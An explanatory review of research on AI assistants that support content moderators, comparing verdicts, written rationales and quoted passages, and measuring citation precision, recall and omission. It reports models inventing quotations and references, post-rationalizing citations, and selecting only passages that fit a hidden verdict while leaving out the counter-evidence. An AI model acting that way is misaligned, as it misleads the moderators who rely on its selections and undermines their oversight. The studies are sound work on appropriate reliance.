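Money didn't have the same effect on Jain and colleagues' raters, who had quotations as well as reasons and a verdict, so they could already find the relevant text easily. One possible explanation is that the hard part was working out whether the text supported the claim, and raters could rely on the written reasons instead of doing that themselves. A maze doesn't require this kind of interpretation.

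### Reasons that a reader can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. A crude explanation can do this even when one that accurately describes the model's reasoning does not. The paper also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the model gives. When a model predicts whether a student will pass, for example, the reader can confirm the explanation's claim that the student missed two classes, but that doesn't establish whether the student will pass.

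Quoted text is better than argument when a criterion depends on something present in the content, such as a threat or the number of people in a study, because the reader can check the answer almost immediately. If the assistant only describes the relevant line, the reader has to find it. But a quotation can't prove that something is absent. If the assistant says that a poster has never replied to another user before, the moderator has to search the poster's history or trust the assistant. Neither a quotation nor an argument can settle what a word like "repeatedly" means in a criterion.

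Written reasons should help more when the reasoning itself needs checking, as in a logic problem where all the facts are on the page. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen et al., 2026) found roughly this pattern. Explanations by a language model were the best form of support for logical reasoning in words, but not for every task.

The same paper shows how easy it is to overstate the case against explanations. In one of its experiments, people recovered from 16.2% of the model's errors when they saw explanations and 37.5% when they saw the model's estimated probabilities, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). But a revised version of the paper reports that differences in error recovery between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). In that revision, the researchers also withdrew the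 phrase "Persuasion Paradox", which they had used in the first version.

Fok and Weld also distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the model turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible bet. If a model is right 95% of the time and a moderator would judge a post with 80% accuracy, accepting the model's verdict is a sensible bet even if that verdict is wrong. Over-reliance as defined earlier is graded by outcome, so some of what experiments count as over-reliance is a sensible bet that happened to fail. Better reasons would help in those cases only by showing the reader which verdicts are wrong.

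### Explanations for one side or both

Si and colleagues tested whether people could find those exceptions. One group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and another saw ChatGPT's explanation. A different group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Another saw both the paragraphs and the ordinary explanation, which cited them.

| What readers saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
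| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and the model's explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both sides were much more accurate than people who saw only its own explanation, but they were less accurate when it was right. In both cases, they were no more accurate than people who saw the paragraphs. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. At that rate, people who saw both sides would be about 69% accurate overall, compared with 73% for people who saw the paragraphs.

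A model that argues for both sides can invent support for the wrong one. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third for wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's explanation in favour repeated that he was third, and its explanation against put him fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't choose between two confident sentences. About 42% of the reasons people gave for their decisions were about which side seemed stronger. Another 27% were that both explanations supported the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't make a case for the wrong one.

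On the wrong verdicts, people who saw both the explanation and the paragraphs scored 43%, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation and 54% for those who saw only the paragraphs. The experiment was too small to show that adding the paragraphs to the explanation helped. People who saw both also took the longest, at about 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the paragraphs alone and one minute for the explanation alone.

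Readers who caught a wrong explanation often had something to check it against. Those who saw only the explanation most often caught the error because the explanation contradicted itself. One claim said, in deliberately flowery words, that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then gave the same places of death and burial. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. When readers who also had the paragraphs caught a wrong explanation, they relied on the paragraphs 64% of the time and on a contradiction only 16% of the time.

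A stronger model would presumably contradict itself less often. Its reasons would then be more reliable overall, but readers of explanations would lose the clue they used most.

People did 8 points better with the explanation than with the paragraphs when ChatGPT was right and 19 points worse when it was wrong, so the explanation would be better overall if fewer than about 30% of verdicts were wrong. That threshold is close to the break-even points in the experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, although the tasks were quite different.

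### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

All of these tasks had correct answers. Jacqueline Lane and her colleagues studied a decision closer to moderation, with some criteria that people can check and others that call for judgement. In their field experiment at MIT Solve, 228 people, including 72 who worked or reviewed for Solve, made 3,002 decisions about 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or that recommendation with a written rationale.

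A proposal had to meet five criteria. Three were fairly factual: whether it had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and relied on technology. The other two, which Solve's staff considered subjective, were whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time.

An early version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, shows how often people made the same decision as the AI. In the "No AI" column, people never saw the AI's recommendation.

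| What the AI recommended | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | about 55% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the increase in agreement with the AI came from the recommendation alone. Adding a rationale made a clear difference only when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds, where agreement rose by another 11 or 12 points. This is the worrying result one would expect from Fok and Weld's account. The rationale made no clear difference when the question was whether a proposal had a prototype, which screeners can check by reading the application, but it did persuade them about whether a proposal was worth a reviewer's time, which they can't check in the same way.

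The click data fit this reading, but they are weaker evidence because the researchers didn't control how much people clicked. When the AI failed a proposal on factual grounds and gave a rationale, people who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule the AI. This pattern didn't appear when the AI gave a rationale for failing a proposal on subjective grounds.

More agreement with the AI wasn't necessarily an improvement. GPT-4 was instructed to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark high enough to screen out more than half of them. It passed 42%. Unaided people passed 68%, people who saw its recommendation passed 62%, and people who also saw its rationale passed 57%.

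*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) concludes that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than with no AI, but that a rationale brought no improvement over a recommendation alone. The researchers had other judges score the proposals, then compared the scores of those that screeners passed and failed. A bigger gap means that screeners were better at telling good proposals from bad ones. For innovativeness, the gap was 0.15 points without AI, 0.37 with a recommendation alone and 0.31 with a rationale, when typical scores were between 3 and 4. Compared with the recommendation alone, the rationale also produced a slightly smaller gap on impact and on fit with the challenge, and a slightly larger one on feasibility.

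The researchers also warn that rationales may lead people to reject promising but unconventional proposals. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a newer version of the paper makes this claim more strongly. It reports that rationales led people to follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning rejections of proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. In that version, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The researchers think that people treated a persuasive text as a substitute for checking the application.

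Solve tried harder to avoid wrongful rejections than any other mistake in its own screening tool. The cycling forum has a similar reason to avoid them if nobody reviews deleted posts.

In this experiment, the rationale had similar effects on Solve's own reviewers and on students, so expertise gave little protection. Expertise may help more when experts know what to look for. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on diagnosing skin cancer in which non-experts deferred to AI help even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A clinician can compare the AI's answer with the features of the lesion, but there is no comparable test for whether an idea deserves a reviewer's time.

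### Marking the words that break the rule

One kind of explanation has helped professional moderators slightly. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts alone, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of an attack or as a dehumanising comparison. On the cycling post, this would mean highlighting "I will reply to every thread you start" and labelling it as a promise to pursue a member.

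Showing moderators the rule didn't change their speed, and most said they looked at it only when in doubt. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of about 18 seconds, which adds up to about 37 hours over 100,000 posts. Accuracy didn't change significantly, and 84% of the moderators preferred the highlighted posts.

These explanations are closer to passages than to written reasons. The label shows what the assistant thinks is wrong, but the evidence for it is a few highlighted words in a post the moderator is reading anyway, so checking it takes almost no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues' model would predict that people use such explanations, and 60% of the moderators said they used them consistently.

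The experiment was only a limited test of whether people catch wrong verdicts. The researchers based the explanations on human annotations, because the best available model produced good ones only about half the time, and then added errors. A tenth of the posts had a wrong explanation but did break the policy, so a moderator who believed the explanation would still have made the right decision. Only another tenth, about 80 posts per condition, broke no rule. Highlighting saved moderators time overall. Encouragingly, it did not make them less accurate on the posts that broke no rule, but it did not make them more accurate either.

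The effect of highlighting on speed also varied a lot between moderators. Nine of the 25 were significantly faster with it, thirteen showed no clear change and three were slower. The three slower moderators had all started with the highlighted posts, so they may have been getting used to an unfamiliar kind of content.

### Deciding before the verdict appears

A designer can change when people see the reasons instead of improving the reasons themselves. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of research on combining people and AI, describes "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think analytically instead of accepting what they are shown. With the simplest, readers make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. With others, they have to wait for the answer or request it.

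Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three in their 2021 paper *To Trust or to Think*. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. This isn't surprising. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

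Some people object to deciding before they see the AI's opinion, but in interviews after the MIT Solve experiment, several screeners asked for the chance to do so, especially on subjective criteria. Their decisions mattered to their organisation, which may have made the extra work seem more worthwhile.

The cycling forum would lose most of the time that a verdict could save, because a moderator would have to judge every post unaided. In return, the verdict would work as a second opinion. In the earlier example of 100 posts, the moderators and the model disagreed on 30, so moderators would recheck only those 30 and miss the ten posts that both got wrong. The model's reasons might also be more useful during the recheck, because the moderator would already have a different answer to compare them with.

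People who have committed to an answer may also overcorrect by defending it, as the participants judging hotel reviews seemed to do when they ignored most of the model's correct advice. The benefit in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a forum that adopts this design may do least for the moderators most inclined to accept the verdict without checking.

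## Do people use passages well when the decision is left to them?

If an assistant returns passages without a verdict, moderators have to read them and decide for themselves whether the content qualifies. In many tools, people skip the evidence, and passages don't help a moderator who hasn't read them.

### Links that few people open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three relevant web pages, both, or neither.

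When there were links, people opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of tasks, depending on what else they saw. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any. People were right in 60% of the tasks where they opened a link and 49% of those where they didn't, and they took about twice as long when they opened one. Careful people may open more links, so this comparison probably overstates how much the pages helped.

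The effect of offering links is clearer, because the researchers decided at random which answers had them.

| What came with Theta's answer | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Links alone helped in both cases. They would do better than an explanation alone if more than about a quarter of the answers were wrong, which is close to the break-even points in the experiments comparing passages with explanations. But even with links, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, and most never looked at the pages that could have corrected them.

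Other information on the screen can change how often people check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw the model's uncertainty about individual relations within an answer clicked on links less than a baseline group. People who saw a single uncertainty rating for the whole answer checked more when the model was wrong than when it was right, as a designer would want.

More detailed evidence doesn't guarantee more careful work either. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that breaks an assistant's answer about scientific papers into claims and compares each one with evidence from the papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than with ordinary citations but edited the text about as much. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from making much use of the evidence.

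### Evidence in the same window

People looked at the evidence far more often when it was already on the page. For *Show me the evidence*, Greta Warren and her colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a model's verdict, its certainty and two boxes that people could open to see the documents behind the verdict. Some participants also saw a written explanation. The model was wrong about half of the claims.

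Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than the explanation (52%), the verdict (41%) or their own knowledge (20%). Explanations made people less thorough. Among those without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

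The researchers suggest several reasons for the contrast with Kim and colleagues' experiment. Opening a box takes less effort than following a link to another site, and the explanations referred directly to the documents. Fact-checking may also have seemed more important than answering trivia, but this difference in importance is unlikely to be the main reason, because people clicked on links only about 7% of the time in an earlier experiment on health questions.

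The task also affected how people used the documents. In a trial version, Warren and her colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. The first three testers often focused on the documents and ignored the model's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study how people evaluate the model, so they instead gave participants five minutes to choose between using the model's prediction and doing more research.

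The final experiment therefore tests whether people use evidence to check a verdict already on the screen, not how well they decide from passages alone. The abandoned version came closer to testing that. Participants used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the incorrect ones, but everyone had access to the documents, so we can't tell how much the documents helped.

People who open a document don't necessarily judge it well. The researchers left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A moderator usually knows who wrote a quoted post, but may be just as impressed by a passage that merely sounds precise.

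### Evidence for and against each answer

Two experiments tested the central proposal of evaluative AI, which is to show evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. In both, the evidence was a chart of how strongly each feature of a case counted for or against an answer, rather than quotations. Participants could also see the features throughout.

In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, 302 people used six features, such as age and location, to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

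| | Recommendation, with evidence for it | Evidence on the predicted band, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three bands, prediction hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score measures how well people's stated probabilities matched what happened. For each house, it is the squared difference between the probability a person assigned to their answer being right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. People with evidence on all three bands had significantly better (lower) scores than either of the other groups, and took no longer.

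However, the improvement was small. Someone who always gave their own answer a 50% probability would have scored 0.25, better than the average in any of the three groups. People with evidence on all three bands also rejected correct predictions more often than people who saw a recommendation, though less often than people who saw partial evidence. Those with partial evidence often couldn't tell which price band it was about and ignored it.

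*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no improvement. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that a person's income was above the median from 20 characteristics, such as age, education and health. Each participant judged four people and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
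| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| The model's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides | 0.185 | 56 |
| The model's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on both sides, if they clicked for it | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group used the design closest to Miller's proposal and had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the groups could easily be chance. All three groups that had evidence took longer, and the extra time was statistically significant in each.

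About 63% of the last group opened the evidence in every round. When describing how they had decided, participants without help mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the last group. Kornowicz suspects that people were leaving some of the thinking to the AI, even though it never gave them a conclusion.

### Why one experiment found a benefit

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Le and colleagues compared evidence with a recommendation that was wrong half the time, and no group in their experiment worked without help. Their result therefore shows that evidence can be better than a poor recommendation, but not that it is better than no help.

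People who saw evidence on all three bands disagreed with right predictions about 7 points more often than people who saw a recommendation, and with wrong predictions about 21 points more often. Even if everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose the right band instead, evidence would lead to more correct answers only if the model were wrong about at least 24% of the houses. The real threshold is probably higher, since some people will have swapped one wrong band for another.

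Kornowicz's model was wrong in 25% of his cases, so on these figures we would expect little difference between showing people evidence and giving them a recommendation, and he found none. The model also could not have helped people much, because its Brier score was 0.178, only slightly better than the 0.200 people scored without help.

His experiment could also have missed a small benefit. He planned it to detect a medium-sized effect, and each participant made only four estimates. Le and colleagues found fairly small effects, and they had 12 judgements from each person.

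How the evidence appeared may also have mattered. Le and colleagues showed evidence for one price band from the start, whereas Kornowicz's last group saw none until they clicked. Those who had to click did worse on average than those who saw the same evidence automatically. The difference was not significant, but it is consistent with the other findings about links and boxes.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

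Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used a yes-or-no question, which is closer to asking whether content qualifies. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people had no help, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some explored evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who explored evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

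The groups did differ in how much evidence they required before saying yes. To measure this, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from their willingness to say yes. If H is the share of real themes that someone finds and F is the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, then:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

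Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling the two kinds apart, and a higher c means they need stronger evidence to say yes.

Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no help, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Evidence alone did not significantly change the threshold. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling the two kinds apart, but did not prevent recommendations from lowering their threshold.

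Suppose a moderator on the cycling forum finds 60% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable posts. If their threshold dropped by 0.34 and their ability stayed the same, they would find 72% of breaches and wrongly flag 17% of acceptable posts. A forum that bans people for breaches should worry about this change, especially if it goes unnoticed because overall accuracy looks the same.

The shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", isn't always harmful. Their participants were cautious about saying yes even without help, so lowering their threshold corrected some misses as well as causing false alarms. The result therefore favors passages mainly when the moderators' own threshold is right.

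Professionals working under time pressure may benefit less from evidence alone. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 trauma clinicians on 12 simulated emergencies, asking whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A display summarising the patient's condition multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.26, which was not a significant improvement. With a recommendation added, the figure was 1.80, which was significant, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

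The clinicians had already heard everything on the display in a spoken report, and in about half of the decisions they gave a first answer before the report ended. Similarly, quoting a short post back to a moderator who has just read it adds nothing new. Passages are more useful when they come from something the moderator hasn't read, such as the poster's history.

### Learning from evidence

Even if passages don't improve today's decisions, they could make moderators better at deciding without help. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. There were three questions on each nutritional fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat:

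1. The first measured what the person already knew.
2. The second came with help from a simulated AI.
3. The third came without help and measured what the person had learned.

Separate experiments, each with 221 to 268 people, tested three kinds of help. One group saw a recommendation and an explanation. Another answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. The last saw only the explanation, which stated the relevant fact but didn't say which meal to choose. Although it is called an explanation, this kind of help is closer to a passage than to the written reasons in other experiments.

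Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement still possible. For someone who got half the first questions right, a gain of 0.34 would mean getting 67% right later. The figures in brackets are for questions in the same experiment that people answered without AI help and were then told only whether they were right.

| Help on the second question | Gain while helped | Gain afterwards, without help |
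| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Explanation only | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions at the time, but people learned from the AI only when they had to work out the answer from the explanation. Repeating the last experiment with new participants gave the same pattern. Making people commit to an answer first, which can reduce over-reliance, didn't help them learn.

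The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments don't show what happens when the evidence is misleading. People who have to think hard about a false statement might remember it too. The explanations were also unusually easy to use. For example, a person who reads that avocados are high in fat can quickly pick the meal with avocado. Le and colleagues use this difference in ease to explain why hiding the prediction worked much less well when their own participants saw evidence on only one price band.

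The third question came a few minutes after the second, so we don't know how long the learning lasted. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.39 compared with 0.26).

When people answered without AI help and then saw whether they were right, along with the same explanation, they learned about as much as when the answer was withheld. A forum could use this method in training, with posts that experienced moderators have already judged, but not on new posts, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

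What moderators learn also depends on what the passages contain. People can use a fact about avocados to judge many meals, but a quotation from Dana's thread gives a moderator little help with the next dispute. Moderators would probably learn more if the assistant showed the relevant wording of the rule alongside the quotation, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Time, missed evidence and misleading evidence

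Passages slow people down even when they don't improve accuracy. If a forum's moderators needed the extra 20 seconds per item that Benk and Miller measured, 1,000 posts would take about five and a half hours longer. The work may not feel harder, though, since Kornowicz's participants reported no more mental effort with evidence than without it.

Readers also make mistakes that a verdict would have prevented. Participants in *Show me the evidence* chose to do more research on 27% of the claims that the model had judged correctly. That may be sensible for a fact-checker, but a moderator with a long queue doesn't have time for it. When an answer depends on several parts of a document, a few passages may not be enough for readers to confirm a true claim, as in the CSIRO experiment on threatened animals.

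The opposite problem arises when the evidence is clear but wrong. For one house in a smaller follow-up by Le and colleagues, the evidence all supported a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw it chose medium, but the price was high. Hiding the model's prediction did not protect these readers, because the model's evidence led them to the same mistake.

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, found a similar risk when they highlighted text for people screening documents. For one question, people had to decide whether a paper described a study of people aged 60 or over, which is a typical inclusion criterion. Highlighting reduced their effort but didn't improve their accuracy, and poor highlighting could lower it. This happened even though the whole text stayed on the screen, so access to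 the context doesn't ensure that people use it.

### How to present passages

The strongest practical lesson is to show passages in the same window as the decision, so that a moderator doesn't have to leave the queue to find out what a post says. The experiments with links and boxes differed in too many ways to show exactly how much placement matters, but the gap between their results was very large. If the content is short, highlighting the relevant words in place works well because the rest stays visible.

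The evidence for showing only a few passages is weaker. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) presents BLIP, a system that finds a minimal set of sentences supporting a model's answer. BLIP first discards large parts of the document, then keeps removing sentences as long as the model still gives an equivalent answer from what remains. Eight people compared its passages with longer extracts from an ordinary search system, both drawn from police reports, legal and financial documents, and scientific papers.

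The eight participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the search extracts 3.1. They thought BLIP showed the right amount of text 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for search. When they had no passages, or found them insufficient, they often searched for keywords, typically trying two and skimming about 18 matches. The ratings are opinions, and the study doesn't report whether participants judged the answers more accurately.

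BLIP's method can also drop evidence for the other side of a contested question, because it keeps only what the model needs to reproduce its own answer. An assistant that leaves the decision to a moderator should instead select a few passages for each side, for example the two strongest for finding a breach and the two strongest against.

Short passages sometimes leave out too much. One of BLIP's extracts from a police report named an officer under the heading "Use of force details", but readers couldn't tell whether that officer had used force. The researchers suggest letting people lengthen or shorten a passage depending on how well they know the subject. Expanding it within the same window would keep the first view short without making the reader search the document.

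On the cycling forum, clicking a quotation would open the messages before and after it in place. If Dana had invited the corrections, the moderator could find that out with one click, but would need a reason to click.

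## Can the passages a model selects be trusted?

If the assistant doesn't quote Dana's invitation, the moderator has no reason to go looking for it. A decision based on passages depends on how the assistant chose them, and the process can go wrong at any of five steps:

1. The assistant finds candidates, such as the post, the rest of the thread and the poster's earlier messages.
2. It selects the few that bear on the criterion.
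3. It copies out the text.
4. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the source.
5. A person or another model checks that the quotation bears on the criterion.

### From finding to checking

A search that covers only the current thread will miss a message Dana wrote elsewhere last month, and no later step can recover it. The model then leaves out most of what the search found. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited about 13% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 20% and DeepSeek 34%. Many of the other pages were presumably irrelevant or repetitive, but a reader who sees only the citations can't check whether they were.

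A model copying a passage may write a plausible quotation instead of a real one. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a book about AI and truth whose author admitted that it contained more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotes. Models also still invent whole sources. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10% to 98%, and was 35% among the five models released in 2026. An assistant that has been given the thread should be less likely to invent anything.

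A program can easily catch invented quotations if it is strict. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) classifies a quotation as "exact" if it is at least 80% similar to a passage. If an assistant inserted "not" into "I will reply to every thread you start until you do", the result would still be 96% similar to the original. Because the program compares a quotation with the whole passage, it would also class that sentence as inaccurate even if the assistant quoted it perfectly from the four-sentence post. A better check searches the passage for the exact quotation and ignores only differences such as capital letters and spacing.

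Even a strict check can't detect missing context. Suppose the poster wrote to Dana, "I'm not going to follow you around, I just want you to read the manual." An assistant could quote this as "going to follow you around", and every word would match. Some checks also accept an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation, which allows "I'm … going to follow you around".

The last step is the hardest to automate. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real legal citations and either replaced the cited case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93–100% of the wrong cases when the replacement came from an unrelated document, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. When they accepted a wrong page, it was usually because the page was on the same topic. Some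 of the changed pages may have supported the claim, since legal analysts disagreed with 12–16% of the labels in a small sample. Similarly, an earlier forum reply to Dana about brakes is on topic but may not be evidence of pursuit.

A stricter checker can also reject more valid evidence. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions but rejected 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of the valid ones but caught just 37% of the wrong pages. If a forum's checker wrongly rejects a passage, the moderator never sees it.

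### Citation precision, citation recall and omission

Researchers usually score citations in two ways. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Suppose the assistant makes four statements about the cycling post:

| Statement | What it cites | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
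| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The poster promises to reply to every thread Dana starts. | The last line of the post | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| The poster has already followed Dana into two threads. | One reply from each thread | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Dana asked the poster to stop. | Dana's question about brake pads | 0 of 1 | No |
| Other members have complained. | Nothing | None | No |

Three of the four citations support their statement, so precision is 75%. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%.

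Citation recall and precision depend only on what the assistant wrote, so neither would change if Dana had invited the poster's corrections and the assistant had left that message out. The assistant could score 100% on both by deleting its last two statements, and the moderator still wouldn't know about the invitation. If the assistant returns passages without statements, precision becomes the share of passages that bear on the criterion, and citation recall no longer applies.

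To detect omission, somebody has to read the full material. Experienced moderators could mark every message that bears on the rule and note which way it points. The forum would then calculate what share of the marked messages the assistant returned, separately for each side:

| Messages pointing | Marked by moderators | Returned by the assistant | Share returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards a breach | 5 | 4 | 80% |
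| Away from a breach | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Either way | 9 | 5 | 56% |

An assistant that returned three of the five and two of the four would have the same total of 56%, but its selection would be much more balanced, so each side needs a separate figure. The forum should also count near-duplicates once and check whether the assistant missed the most important messages, since one invitation from Dana can outweigh several angry replies.

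This measure takes a lot of work, and it is less reliable when moderators disagree. Even on the simpler question of whether a citation is accurate, pairs of human raters in *EJAI* (2026) agreed only 86.5% of the time. A forum could still use the measure on a sample of perhaps 100 threads.

In a similar test without the two sides, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested how well seven research agents could find studies of how calcium binds to a heart protein. Five of the agents invented no papers, but even the best agent missed about half of the references on an expert's list.

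### Passages that support an answer and passages that led to it

A passage can support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. ("RAG" means answering from retrieved documents.) A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer first, then cite whichever document mentions Berlin. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

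To test for it, they had Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, answer questions from five documents. They then copied a few words of its answer into a different document and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that the last of these figures is hard to interpret, because a model that has already cited a document will probably cite it again. When they reran the test with a smaller model, it cited such documents every time, even when they planted nothing. They also counted a citation only if the model attached it to the statement they had copied from. By that count, the citation rate for relevant but previously uncited documents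 was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 3% on a set that used other web pages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead.

A moderator who only wants to verify a statement needn't care much whether the model used the passage it quotes, since the article about Ledger proves the point either way. But it matters a great deal when the moderator has to reach a decision from the passages. Suppose the assistant reads the thread, settles on "breach", and then looks for lines that fit. It quotes the promise and the two earlier replies, and leaves out Dana's invitation because it doesn't fit. Each quotation is accurate and relevant, but the moderator gets only the case for a breach, even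 though the assistant never states that verdict.

Telling the model to quote first and decide later doesn't fully prevent its verdict from influencing which passages it selects, since it may have settled on an answer while reading. A forum can test for this by running the assistant many times on the same borderline posts and recording its hidden verdict each time. If it returns 80% of the passages that point towards a breach when it concludes "yes" but only 40% when it concludes "no", its selection and its verdict are correlated. The test wouldn't show which one causes the other, but either way the passages would convey the model's verdict to the reader.

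ContextCite is a more direct way to learn what a model relied on. It deletes parts of the source at random and checks which deletions change the model's answer. *SelfCite* (2025) compares this method with a model trained to cite individual sentences. Even ContextCite can't find a message that should have influenced the answer but didn't.

### How models learn to quote

An influential early system was GopherCite, which DeepMind built from a language model with 280 billion parameters. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe how it worked:

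1. Google Search found pages relevant to a question.
2. The model wrote an answer, followed by a quotation in a special notation. Inside the quotation, the software allowed it to produce only text that appeared in the source.
3. Human raters compared pairs of responses, and marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.
4. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these ratings. The researchers used it to train GopherCite further and to pick the best of up to 64 attempts.

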